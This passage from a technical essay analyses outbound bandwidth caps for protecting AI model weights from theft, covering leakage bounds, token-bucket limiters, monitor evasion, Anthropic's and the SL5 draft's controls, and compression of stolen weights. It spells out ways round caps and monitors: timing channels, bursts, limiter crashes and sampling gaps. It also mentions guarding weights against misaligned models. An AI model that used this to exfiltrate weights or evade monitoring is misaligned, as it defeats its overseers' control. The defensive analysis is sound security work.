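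Suppose a server streams each token in its own packet and can delay the packet by any of 1,024 intervals that the recipient can tell apart. The delay then carries 10 bits. A 4-byte token carries at most 32 bits, so a cap that counts only the text misses almost a quarter of the 42 bits that could leak. If the cap counts the whole 66-byte packet, which is 528 bits, the delay adds only about 2% to the counted total. Counting packet overhead makes the cap look wasteful, but uncounted signals can then add much less to what the cap allows.

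The order of messages, their lengths and the choice of recipient account can carry data in the same way. A reply that never comes is also a signal, though formal definitions sometimes leave this out. Yasuoka and Terauchi, for example, treat an output that stops early as equal to any longer output that begins the same way. To rely on the bound, a defender has to count the early stop as a separate transcript.

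An operator can remove most of the timing signal by releasing messages only at fixed times. The upper limit on leakage can also be lower than the number of bytes sent, if the operator can show that honest software would have produced only a few of the possible replies.

### What one run can show

An observer can check whether a server has kept to a bandwidth cap, a practical advantage that few other guarantees about secrecy have. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why. The paper models a system as a set of traces, each the record of one run. Some rules apply to each trace by itself, such as a rule that a program may not write to the network after it has read from a file. A program that breaks this rule does so at a definite moment, and nothing it does later can undo the breach. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. "No more than N bytes leave today"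 is also a safety property. The server breaks it when byte N + 1 crosses the boundary, so a counter is enough to detect the breach.

No single trace can show a breach of noninterference. Suppose a server's log contains a question about the capital of Turkey and the answer "Ankara". To find out whether the answer depended on the weights, someone has to ask the question again with different weights and compare the answers. Clarkson and Schneider used the term "hyperproperties" for policies like this one, which concern a set of possible runs.

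They also describe a problem that is especially relevant to language models. Suppose a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule about which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so in that sense it is secure. A second system that always outputs the secret bit does only what the first could have done, yet it leaks the secret every time. A compromised model server can leak weights in the same way, by encoding pieces of them in its choice of words, which is partly random anyway. Every reply is one that an honest server could have sent. A byte limit does not have this weakness, because if every possible run of a system stays within the limit, any selection of those runs does too.

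Yasuoka and Terauchi worked out how many runs it takes to show that a program leaks more than q bits. On Smith's measure, when all secrets are equally likely, the leakage of a deterministic program is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs it can produce. Proving that the leakage exceeds q bits therefore takes 2<sup>q</sup> + 1 runs whose outputs all differ.

| Claim about the server | Runs needed to prove it false |
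|---|---|
| At most N bytes left | 1 |
| It leaks nothing (noninterference) | 2 |
| It leaks at most 8 bits | 257 |
| It leaks at most 32 bytes | about 10<sup>77</sup> |

Checking a bound is harder with Shannon's measure, because no fixed number of runs is enough. Reading the program's code instead of running it is not easy either. Yasuoka and Terauchi, in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow*, had already studied how hard it is to decide whether a given program stays within a given leakage bound. Their 2012 results cover toy programs whose variables can only be true or false. Even without loops, and with the bound fixed in advance, the problem is coNP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Loops make it harder still, and the software that serves a large model is far more complicated than these toy programs.

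A cap limits leakage without any analysis of the program's code. If no run can send more than N bits, the program has only about 2<sup>N</sup> possible outputs and cannot leak more than about N bits. But the cap also stops harmless traffic. A server that streamed a terabyte of public films would reveal nothing about the weights, yet a cap would restrict it just as it restricts theft.

The bound also applies retroactively. An operator who never enforced a limit but has counted every outbound byte since installing the model can use the total as N, provided the thief could not alter the count.

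### The thief needs only a good-enough copy

Guessing the exact file is the wrong test for a model, because a thief could use any set of weights that works about as well, and there are a vast number of those. For example, slightly rounding every weight changes the whole file but may barely change the model's answers.

In the 20-bit example, suppose the thief can use any number whose first 10 bits match the secret's. With no leak, a guess now succeeds one time in 1,024. Eight bits of output raise the chance to one in four, and ten bits make success certain, even if the other ten bits of the secret never leak.

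The coin-tossing proof covers this case without any change, because it never specified what the thief was trying to achieve. Let success mean that the thief ends up with a model that reaches a certain score on certain tests. Write the chance of managing this with no leak as one in 2<sup>K</sup>. Then

**chance of stealing a good-enough model ≤ 2<sup>N − K</sup>**

K is roughly the smallest number of bits that would specify a good-enough model to this particular thief. If the total leak, N, is 10 bits less than K, the thief's chance of success is at most one in 1,024. If it is 100 bits less, the chance is negligible. Once N reaches K, the formula allows a chance of 100%, so the cap no longer guarantees safety.

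N is everything that has left since the thief got in, so a daily cap guarantees safety only for a limited time. If K were 100 GB, a cap of 1 TB a day would guarantee safety for 2.4 hours. With the same K, RAND's example limit for its SL4 level, 5% of the weights' size per year, would protect a 1 TB model for two years.

Attacks can show that K is small. If someone can compress a model into k bits and unpack a copy that is still good enough, then a thief with no access could toss k coins, unpack the result and succeed with a probability of at least 1 in 2<sup>k</sup>, so K is at most k. The upper bounds measured so far are well below the size of the original files. RAND's advice to treat the weights as no more than a tenth of their size in memory is a safety margin against future compression, and the experts who gave it did not derive it from a proof.

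A defender needs to know a size below which the weights cannot be compressed, and nobody has proved one for a real model. A simple counting argument shows that fewer than one file in 500 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short messages than long ones. But this applies to files picked at random, and training makes a model's weights very far from random. For one particular file, a proof is unlikely. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that for any fixed set of axioms there is a length such that no particular file can be proved, from those axioms, to have a shortest description longer than that. The length depends on the axioms, and for ordinary mathematics it is almost certainly tiny next to a terabyte.

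A much shorter description of a good-enough model probably exists in the code and settings that trained it. A thief who already had similar training data and a large enough computing cluster could build a comparable model from perhaps 50 MB of source code, without the weights. The cost stops most thieves from doing this. Setting a realistic floor would therefore require specifying how much data and computing power the thief has, then proving that no computation within those limits could produce a good-enough model from fewer bits. That resembles proving that nobody can break a cipher, and cryptographers have no such proof for the ciphers in everyday use. They trust those ciphers because many capable people have tried to break them and failed. Failed attempts to compress models are the same kind of evidence, but fewer people have tried, and for a much shorter time.

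K also depends on what the thief already has. K is zero for a rival who can train an equally good model, so a cap provides no meaningful protection against that rival. If the secret is an adapter for a public model, K is at most the size of the adapter. The worst case may be a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a backup or from recording a transfer between two sites. That thief needs only the key, which is far too small for a cap to block.

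### Keys too large to steal

Cryptographers have built systems on the same idea, with the proof that is missing for model weights. Big-key cryptography makes a secret key enormous so that malware on the owner's computer can send out only a small part of it.

Dziembowski suggested a 5 GB key and supposed that the attacker could retrieve perhaps 0.5 GB of it. He thought it would often be hard to send that much unnoticed, whereas a virus could post a 1 KB key to a public discussion group for its author to collect anonymously. The virus may run any efficient computation on the key before choosing what to send. Di Crescenzo, Lipton and Walfish (2006) named the assumption of limited retrieval the bounded retrieval model. They expected the limit to come partly from intrusion detection systems, which can easily detect large and repeated access to stored data.

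A protocol that Kelsey and Schneier proposed, and that Dziembowski later proved secure, shows how a partial leak can be harmless. To check that a user is genuine, a server requests the bits at randomly chosen positions in the key. If it requests 100 bits, a thief who has copied a tenth of the key knows about 10 of them and must guess the other 90. Each answer has a 55% chance of being right on average, so the chance that all 100 are right is about one in 10<sup>26</sup>.

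A cleverer thief would use the 0.5 GB to store a lossy compressed copy of the whole key. The best possible copy of that size gets about 68% of the bits right. The chance that all 100 answers are correct is then about 3 in 10<sup>17</sup>, which is far better than before but still useless to the thief.

Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016), in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, applied the idea to encryption in which the same key encrypts and decrypts a message. Their main lemma limits the chance of predicting the key's bits at random positions, even after half the key has leaked. The software picks new random positions for each message and turns the bits there into an ordinary short key. The added burden of the long key is almost entirely storage. Their most efficient schemes rely on the assumption that a hash function behaves like a perfectly random one, and they also give a slower scheme that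 doesn't need this assumption. Such systems are slowed mainly by the number of times they access the disk that holds the key, and Bellare and Dai (2017) reduced that number by reading the key in blocks.

The owner of a big key generates it at random, so a 5 GB key contains 5 GB of information, and no future compression method will shrink it. *IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (2022), which extends the approach to encryption where a user's name or address serves as the public key, names this property in its title. Model weights are not guaranteed to be incompressible. Adding random numbers to the file would not help, because the thief would leave them behind.

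The protocol also makes a damaged copy of the key useless, since one wrong bit in 100 is enough for the server to reject it. A copy of a model, however, may answer almost as well as the original despite small errors in every weight, so a thief could still use it.

Big keys might still help protect encrypted backups, but the proofs only cover messages encrypted after the leak. Dziembowski points out that a virus present during a session can take that session's key, because it is short. Similarly, an intruder on a server that holds the big key could compute the short key for an existing backup and send only that. If a 1 TB backup were split into a billion 1 KB pieces, each with its own 32-byte key, the short keys would total 32 GB. It would then be easier to send the big key itself, which is 5 GB, so splitting the backup would raise the amount the thief has to send from 32 bytes to 5 GB. Keeping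 the backup's key off the inference servers would be simpler.

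## How a cap is enforced and checked

The leakage bound is only as reliable as the equipment that limits the outgoing bytes. In the basic design, data can leave only through a single cable, and a simple device on that cable counts bytes and holds back any excess.

### One exit

The crudest way to enforce a cap is to use a slow network link. An Ethernet port built for 100 megabits per second can send at most 1.08 TB a day, whatever software runs behind it. The port must be physically incapable of anything faster, because many modern ports negotiate their speed with the equipment at the other end. The next common speed is ten times higher, so an operator who wants a cap of 3 TB a day needs a device that can limit traffic to a chosen rate.

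That device only has to read the length of each packet. It needs no decryption keys and can run on a small chip without an operating system, so a thief who has taken over a server will find few bugs in the device to exploit with malformed packets. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the same simplicity among the advantages of a related measure, which limits traffic between groups of AI chips. Those limits would let outsiders check that nobody is using the chips to train a new model.

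Only outgoing data needs a limit. Optical links usually carry incoming and outgoing data on separate fibres, so prompts, documents and new versions of the model can arrive at full speed while answers pass through the limiter.

Closing every other route is harder. Servers usually have a second network port for remote management, run by its own small computer. In a rented cloud, a thief may be able to copy files into another customer's storage without using the internet connection. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans wireless devices from the areas that hold the weights, requires operators to remove or disable the wireless hardware in all equipment there, and calls for shielded racks that block radio emissions.

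The size of the weights also makes them hard to steal through slow channels. To take 1 TB in a year, a thief needs a channel of about 250 kilobits per second, or 25 if the weights compress to a tenth of their size. Signals sent through fan noise or power consumption are usually far slower than that, so a defender who cares only about weights can mostly ignore them. A forgotten management port running at one gigabit per second, however, is about 4,000 times faster than the 250 kilobits per second needed.

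### How the limiter counts

The standard way to limit a data rate is a token bucket. Each token, called a credit here to avoid confusion with a language model's tokens, is permission to send one byte. The bucket gains r credits every second and can hold at most b. A 1,000-byte packet may leave only if the bucket holds at least 1,000 credits, and the device then removes 1,000. Otherwise the device delays or discards the packet. The long-run rate limit is r, and b is the burst allowance, the amount that can leave at once after a quiet period.

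The method comes with an exact guarantee:

**bytes sent in any period of t seconds ≤ b + r × t**

We can show this by adding the bytes sent since any chosen moment to the credits left in the bucket. The sum starts at b or less, because nothing has been sent and the bucket holds at most b credits. It rises by at most r each second. Sending a packet doesn't change it, because each byte sent uses one credit. After t seconds the sum is therefore at most b + r × t. Since the credits can't fall below zero, the bytes sent can't exceed that figure.

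A cap of 1 TB a day works out to 11.6 MB per second. With a burst allowance of 50 GB, at most 1.05 TB can leave in any 24 hours and about 92 GB in any hour. Once empty, the allowance takes 72 minutes to refill. If it is full, a thief on a 100-gigabit link can send the first 50 GB in four seconds.

A thief who uses everything the limiter permits needs (S − b) / r seconds to steal S bytes, where b is the burst allowance in bytes and r is the rate limit in bytes per second. With an allowance of 50 GB and a limit of 1 TB per day, stealing a 1 TB model takes 22.8 hours, a little over an hour less than it would without the allowance. For a copy compressed to 100 GB, the allowance halves the time from 2.4 hours to 72 minutes. The limiter doesn't slow the theft of an adapter smaller than 50 GB, which can be sent at the full speed of the network link.

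A counter that resets at midnight gives a much weaker guarantee than a token bucket, whose limit holds for every 24-hour period. With a daily quota of 1 TB, a thief can use one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after, sending out 2 TB in under three minutes on the same link.

### Busy hours

Customer demand varies over the day. If a site sends 1 TB on an average day, and its traffic rises and falls smoothly between zero at night and twice the average rate at the peak, customers need about 320 GB more during the busy half of the day than a cap set at the average rate allows. A burst allowance of 50 GB would still leave about 270 GB of answers waiting at the end of the busy period, and the last of them would arrive more than six hours late.

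The operator can raise the long-run rate to match the peak, raise the burst allowance to cover the whole busy period, or put two limiters in a row and do both.

| Limiter | Most that can leave in any hour | Most that can leave in any day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB a day, 50 GB burst (answers arrive late) | 92 GB | 1.05 TB |
| 2 TB a day, 5 GB burst | 88 GB | 2.0 TB |
| 1 TB a day, 320 GB burst | 362 GB | 1.32 TB |
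| The previous two in a row | 88 GB | 1.32 TB |

With two limiters in a row, every packet must pass both, so the lower figure in each column applies. The pair also leaves less spare bandwidth for a thief who wants to avoid delaying customers. If the operator sets the lower rate 10% above average traffic, only about 100 GB a day is unused, and stealing a 1 TB model using only that spare bandwidth takes ten days, instead of one day under the second limiter alone.

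Keeping the margin that small takes work because traffic grows. If traffic grew at the recent pace of Google's API, nearly 14% a month, it would use up a 10% margin in about three weeks, so the operator would have to raise the cap more than a dozen times a year. Doubling the cap every six months instead would mean fewer changes to supervise but would leave much more unused bandwidth for a thief.

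### Ten sites with separate caps

A thief who takes a different tenth of the weights from each of ten sites can use the combined burst allowances of all ten, as well as their combined caps. Suppose each site has a cap of 1 TB a day and a burst allowance of 50 GB, and the thief needs 100 GB from each. The first 50 GB leaves each site in four seconds and the rest takes 72 minutes. Stealing all the weights from one site would take 22.8 hours. Cutting the burst allowance to 5 GB per site would lengthen the ten-site theft to about two and a quarter hours.

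Separate caps also tend to add up to more than the whole service needs. Each cap has to cover its site's busiest hour, even if sites in different time zones peak at different times. Each also needs room for its site's share of the work if another site fails, which is an extra 11% with ten sites and an extra 100% with two.

The operator could set a single worldwide allowance and have a central service divide it among the sites every hour. This would avoid wasting allowance on sites that don't need it, but a thief could then attack the central service, its keys or its administrators. A compromise is to give each site a fixed cap with a small burst allowance, and to send customers to another site when theirs runs short.

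A site can also limit the external bandwidth of each group of machines that serves one copy of the model. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing data centres into such groups, called pods, and restricting each one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, exchange about 1.4 MB of tokens per second with the outside, or 124 GB a day, which suggests how tight a pod's limit could be. If the limit were set at that rate, a thief who had broken into only that pod would need about five and a half days to send out the model at one byte per parameter, however much traffic the rest of the site produced.

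### Traffic that does not fit

Answers to customers are easy to fit under a cap because they are small. Operators also need to move weights, logs and research data, and if they do so through exceptions to the cap, a thief can use those exceptions too.

Copying the weights to other sites is the largest of these flows. Sending a 3 TB model to nine other sites would take 27 days under a cap of 1 TB a day, because the sending site must transmit 27 TB. The cap does not limit the receiving sites, since it counts only outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues require anything larger than the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, and they forbid direct network connections between the enclosures that hold weights ("Weight Enclaves"). A single drive can hold 3 TB, so a courier can deliver the weights faster than the capped network.

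The operator could instead allow one exempt transfer over the network. The limiter would let through only a particular encrypted file, checking each piece against a list of approved cryptographic fingerprints, so a thief could not slip other data into the transfer. But anyone who recorded the transfer would need only the key to decrypt the file. The SL5 draft proposes keeping such keys in a secure part of the AI chip that the host server cannot read. Sending the file by courier would avoid the risk of someone recording the transfer.

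Training one model across several sites is much harder to reconcile with a cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that each training step of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 might take ten seconds and produces about 1.34 TB of gradients, the corrections to the weights that copies of the model must share. At 1 TB a day, sharing the gradients from one step would take 32 hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules. They speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning might exchange their updates once a day on physical drives.

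Loading a model onto its chips also exceeded the 1 MB-per-second limit in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests. They suggest measuring traffic over longer periods, allowing rare bursts, or having a trusted server check the weights before passing them on. Allowing rare bursts is reasonable when the aim is to detect training, which needs constant communication. But it would defeat a cap meant to prevent theft, because a thief needs only one burst the size of the model. A limiter that counts only outgoing bytes lets models load without an exception, provided the weights move within the boundary or into it.

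Logs can easily be larger than the answers they describe. If output is 10% of the tokens a model processes, a server that also sends every prompt and answer to outside storage sends out about eleven times as much text as it would without logging. The operator can avoid this by recording conversations at a gateway outside the boundary, which they pass through anyway. Memory dumps are a bigger problem because a full dump of the chips' memory from a crashed server with eight 80 GB chips may take up 640 GB, and much of it may be weights. Engineers would have to examine such dumps inside the boundary.

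Staff who only chat with the model need about as much data as customers do, but researchers may want far more. To study how a model works, they often record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. A model with 60 layers and 8,000 two-byte activations per layer produces 960 KB per token, 240,000 times as much as the token's text. Exporting the activations for a million tokens would use almost all of a 1 TB daily allowance. Thiergart and colleagues therefore place such research inside the enclave, along with training and fine-tuning. They also suggest removing a model's private reasoning from its answers and summarising results before they leave. For experiments, they suggest that the protected model send out only a high-level plan, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

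### What has to be trusted

A cap lets the operator stop trusting the inference servers, but some things still have to work.

| Trusted part | How it can fail | How someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The counter | It misses packets, overflows or runs on a clock that a thief can speed up | Prove the code correct and compare its total with an independent count |
| The configuration | The real rate or burst allowance is higher than the operator believes | Read the settings and try to exceed them |
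| The wiring | Another cable, radio or storage link goes around the device | Trace and seal every connection, and inspect them again later |
| The authority to raise the limit | A thief steals it, or tricks the person who holds it | Require two people and physical access, and review every change |

A formal proof is most useful for the counter. The argument for the token bucket takes only a few steps, and an engineer could turn it into a computer-checked proof that the device's code stays within b + r × t for every possible sequence of packets. The proof would have to cover cases that ordinary testing may miss. For example, a 32-bit byte counter returns to zero after 4.3 GB, which takes a third of a second on a 100-gigabit link. The bucket should also be empty after each restart, because if it is full, a thief who can crash the device once a minute gets 50 GB a minute and has a 1 TB model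 in 20 minutes.

The proof would cover the code but not the hardware around it. If the device sets its clock from the network, a thief who can make the clock run at ten times the correct speed can send ten times as much data as the cap allows. A built-in quartz clock is typically accurate to about 50 parts per million, an error of 50 MB in a cap of 1 TB.

A limiter must break the connection when it loses power, unlike some network appliances, which connect their two sides directly so that customers stay online. If an operator installs two limiters side by side for reliability, each has its own bucket, so two devices set to 1 TB a day allow 2 TB. Putting them in series keeps the cap at 1 TB even if one of them lets everything through, but then either device can take the service offline. For a similar reason, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers in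 series on links between facilities. They list backup arrangements for devices that block traffic on failure as an open question.

An auditor can test the configuration by trying to exceed the cap, and the US government security control that the SL5 draft builds on requires regular exfiltration tests. The auditor can also ask the network carrier how many bytes it received. If the carrier's total is higher than the limiter's, the limiter is missing some traffic. If the totals agree, the count is probably right, but there could still be a second cable that neither party is measuring. Only a physical search can find such a cable, and it shows the wiring only as it was that day.

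The authority to raise the cap may be the easiest part to attack, because engineers use it in their normal work. A thief could flood the service with long requests at the busiest hour and wait for an engineer to raise the cap to restore service. Anthropic requires employees who want access to weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. The same procedure would suit changes to a cap. The expiry matters most, because without it an emergency increase stays in place until someone reverses it.

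### A monitor that a thief could fool

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype shows the problem with running measuring software on the machines it measures. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, by a 100-gigabit link and installed a small program on each to report network traffic. Training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers. Answering text prompts used about 10 KB per second, and generating images peaked at 700 KB per second. They concluded that a limit of 1 MB per second would separate training from inference.

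They then tried to hide a training run with DiLoCo, a method in which the two servers train separately and share results only occasionally, in this case every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the run still produced bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, which triggered the alert.

The monitor sampled traffic only every 15 seconds, however, so a program could send its data between samples and escape the first alert. A second alert would go off once the total reached 2 GB in an hour, but a 100-gigabit link can carry more than 187 GB in 15 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that a hard limit at the same threshold does not have this weakness, because the device holds back every packet over the limit regardless of how often traffic is sampled. Measuring traffic and raising an alarm therefore gives much weaker protection than throttling at the same threshold.

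The prototype also monitored only the main network port and the connections inside each server, not the management networks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the results "trivially spoofable" because the owner of the servers controlled all the software. They write that for an outsider to rely on the figures, the owner would have to vouch that the monitor covers every link and that nobody has altered its reports, ideally with cryptographic evidence from the hardware. A defender needs the same two assurances about a cap, so the limiter has to be a separate machine that the inference servers cannot reconfigure.

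### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company adopted bandwidth controls when it released Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 is Anthropic's set of safeguards for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. The company had added more than 100 security controls and described the bandwidth limit as more unusual and experimental than the others it highlighted.

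Anthropic gave three reasons for limiting outbound bandwidth. The work had required the company to find out how data leaves its internal systems, which had already improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. Over time, the company expected to make the limits low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. The limits were also useful preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, which the company might eventually have to do.

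The second reason is a goal that Anthropic's wording implies it had not reached in May 2025. The company called the controls "preliminary" and gave no figure for the limit. It also said it was still reducing exceptions and bypasses to its security controls in general. Exceptions to a bandwidth cap could matter more than the official rate. Outside experts had reviewed the early design of the whole set of controls and suggested improvements, but a design review cannot show how much data the finished system lets through.

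In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the controls as "network-level restrictions" that make the theft of weights slower and easier to detect. This description is more modest than the 2025 goal, and it leaves unclear whether a dedicated device or ordinary network software enforces the limit. Another control on the same list prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. It is an important complement to the cap because a copy made within the cloud provider's own network might never reach a metered exit.

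The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's report also lists the security of model weights, along with sandboxing, among its "blocking interventions" against misaligned models in internal use, so the company relies on the same protections against its own models as against human thieves. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document, bandwidth limits are still one of ten listed controls. Anthropic has blacked out caveats on six of them without revealing which six, so readers cannot tell whether the cap has a known weakness.

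Anthropic does not intend these protections to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with previously unknown exploits. In its blog, it says it believes no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. It is also concerned that it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is not equally mature. This matters for caps because each new provider brings its own network, with exits that someone has to find and limit, and a thief can copy the weights out as fast as the least restricted exit allows.

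### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues ask for more than Anthropic has described. Their draft requires hardware to enforce the limit on each Weight Enclave, along with monitoring for hidden data and unusual traffic. It allows only approved, signed software to run inside the enclave.

The draft states that this approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they are not, it directs organisations to use other controls. It sets no numerical limit. Operators are supposed to choose one that makes theft infeasible within an acceptable time, given the size of the model and the expected attacker. The draft lists the right thresholds as an open question, along with whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a building.

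A tight limit is more practical on the SL5 network than for a public service. The network has no connection to the outside world, and its main intended user is a developer whose models do AI research internally. A thief who gets data out of an enclave must still cross a second boundary to get it out of the network.

The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind, and several Anthropic staff as having had a part in the draft, but say that those listed do not necessarily endorse everything in it. The security chiefs' involvement shows interest in the idea, but it is not evidence that OpenAI or Google DeepMind has installed such limits.

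### Older limits on slow leaks

In 1985, the US Department of Defense published numerical guidance on slow leaks through covert channels in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Covert channels pass information through parts of a system that its designers did not intend for communication. For example, a program with access to secrets might keep a disk busy or idle to signal ones and zeros to a program without access.

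The Orange Book classed a covert channel faster than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered channels slower than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, since removing them could badly slow the system for legitimate users. It also advised designers to provide, where possible, a way to audit the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

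| Rate | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit every 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 4.3 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 1 TB per day | 3 millionths of a second | 1 day |

A cap of 1 TB a day is more than 900,000 times the rate that the Orange Book called high. Both rates can be sensible because the secrets differ so much in size. A military system in 1985 held documents and keys, and even a channel the Orange Book called "acceptable" could leak a key within minutes. The Orange Book had no secret of a known, enormous size from which to work out a safe rate, so it used the speed of a terminal and the burden on users. A defender of model weights can work out a cap from the size of the model and the delay required.

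The US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump, which Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz described in 1993, was designed to address a covert channel that arises when a low-security system sends messages to a high-security one. The sender needs an acknowledgement of each message to know whether to resend it. A malicious program on the high-security side can leak secrets to the low-security side by delaying these acknowledgements in a pattern.

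The Pump sits between the two systems and stores each message in a buffer. It sends the acknowledgment itself instead of waiting for the receiver's, after a random delay whose average follows the receiver's recent speed. The malicious program can influence only the average delay, and only gradually. Some information still leaks, because the Pump has to slow the sender when the receiver falls behind to keep the buffer from overflowing.

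A Pump could not replace a cap on a model service, because the service has to send answers out. It could help with large incoming transfers, which also produce outgoing traffic. Under the internet's usual protocol, a machine that receives 1 TB in full-sized packets and acknowledges every second one sends back about 340 million acknowledgements of at least 40 bytes each, or nearly 14 GB. That is more than a quarter of the 50 GB burst allowance used above, and a thief could hide data in the contents and timing of those packets. If a device at the boundary sent the acknowledgements instead, the servers that hold the weights would have to send almost none of that traffic.

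## How small a stolen copy can be made

The limiter caps how many bytes can leave in a day, but a thief can shrink the model file before sending it. The file is larger than it needs to be, and a thief who accepts some damage to the model can shrink it much further. Published estimates of the reduction range from one third to a factor of 160.

The clearest measure of compression is bits per parameter, the size of the file in bits divided by the number of weights. "Ten times smaller" is ambiguous because the original may be a 16-bit file or the 4-bit file that many operators now keep on their servers.

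### Compression that loses nothing

Lossless compression, the kind used in ZIP files, preserves the weights exactly. It works on 16-bit weights because their usual format wastes space. The format resembles scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size of the number) and seven for the digits. Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but nearly all weights are small fractions. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) found only about 40 of the 256 in use, some far more often than others.

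Short codes for the common exponents bring the average exponent down from 8 bits to about 2.6. The signs and digits look almost random and barely compress, so each weight still needs 10 to 11 bits. This helps explain why weights are generally harder to compress than text, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes. Zhang and colleagues used this method to reduce Meta's Llama-3.1-405B from 812 GB to 551 GB while keeping its outputs identical bit for bit.

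Files that use fewer bits per weight have less redundancy for compression to remove. *To Compress or Not?* (2025) put the theoretical minimum for 8-bit weights at about 4.67 bits each, but its method saved at most 26.9% in practice, according to *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026). In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026), Tan, Chen and colleagues found that a perfect code would shrink well-made 4-bit files by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

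| Format of a model with a trillion parameters | File size | After lossless compression |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 TB | 1.4 TB |
| 8-bit | 1 TB | 0.73 TB at best |
| 4-bit, well made | 0.5 TB | 0.38 to 0.45 TB |

Tan and colleagues also report that some 4-bit files could be made 6 to 10 times smaller with no further loss, but those files came from plain conversions that gave most weights the same few values. They held only 0.4 to 0.7 bits of information per weight, so the conversion had probably discarded much of the original model before lossless compression began. For a thief who wants an exact copy, lossless compression cuts the transfer time by about a third at most.

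### Rounding the weights

Quantization saves more space by rounding each weight to one of a small number of levels, such as the 16 that four bits allow. The better methods divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own scale, which adds a fraction of a bit per weight.

Rounding to 8 bits usually does little harm. Zhang and colleagues cite ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. For coding, the 16-bit Llama-3.1-405B scored 1293 and an 8-bit version scored 1277. With that gap, people would prefer the original about 52% of the time, a difference that would matter little to a thief. Small models can lose more accuracy. Rounding the weights and intermediate values of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 8 bits lowered its score on a set of reasoning tests from 48.8% to 44.3%.

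Developers increasingly train their models to work well with weights rounded to 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek simulates this rounding in the later stages of training. It does so for the model's experts, the sub-networks that take up most of the memory. A thief who breaks into a server running such a model finds a file that is already close to a quarter of the 16-bit size and that the developer has trained to work well. The thief can copy it out faster than a 16-bit file, but has less room to compress it further.

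### Compressing first and repairing later

A thief can compress a model further than an operator who quantizes it for everyday use, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run quickly in its compressed form and the thief can use computing power to repair it after the transfer. To test how much this helps, Brown and colleagues compressed two open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, far beyond the usual limits, restored them to full-sized files and trained the damaged models further on ordinary text and instructions.

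They then tested each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, and on how well it predicted ordinary web text, measured as a loss (lower is better). Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the table also shows how much of the original model's advantage over guessing each copy kept.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU | Advantage over guessing kept | Loss on web text |
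|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 56.5 | 100% | 3.28 |
| Repaired copy | 2.03 | 55.5 | 97% | 3.33 |
| Repaired copy | 1.15 | 54.9 | 95% | 3.69 |
| Repaired copy | 0.58 | 48.4 | 74% | 4.27 |
| Random weights, same training | n/a | 25.6 | 2% | 6.07 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 70.5 | 100% | 2.55 |
| Repaired copy | 3.01 | 65.5 | 89% | 2.81 |
| Repaired copy | 2.26 | 61.2 | 80% | 3.16 |
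| Repaired copy | 1.5 | 48.5 | 52% | 3.22 |
| Random weights, same training | n/a | 27.4 | 5% | 6.0 |

(Brown and colleagues' own table labels the copies with the fewest bits "low compression", which is the wrong way round.)

The most important control was the random weights, which still scored at about the level of guessing after the same repair training. The knowledge in the repaired copies must therefore have come from the compressed files. The training also took little compute. For the smaller model, it used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the 7 trillion used to train Qwen2 originally.

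Brown and colleagues' method clearly beats ordinary quantization only at very few bits per parameter. At 1.15 bits, Qwen2-1.5B did no better than guessing when compressed with AQLM, a leading method for models that must run in compressed form. At 3.01 bits, Qwen2-7B scored 65.6 with AQLM and 65.5 with Brown and colleagues' method.

MMLU makes the 1.15-bit copy look better than it is. The copy's score fell by only 1.6 points, but its loss rose by 0.41, which means it gave the correct next token, on average, about a third less probability than the original did.

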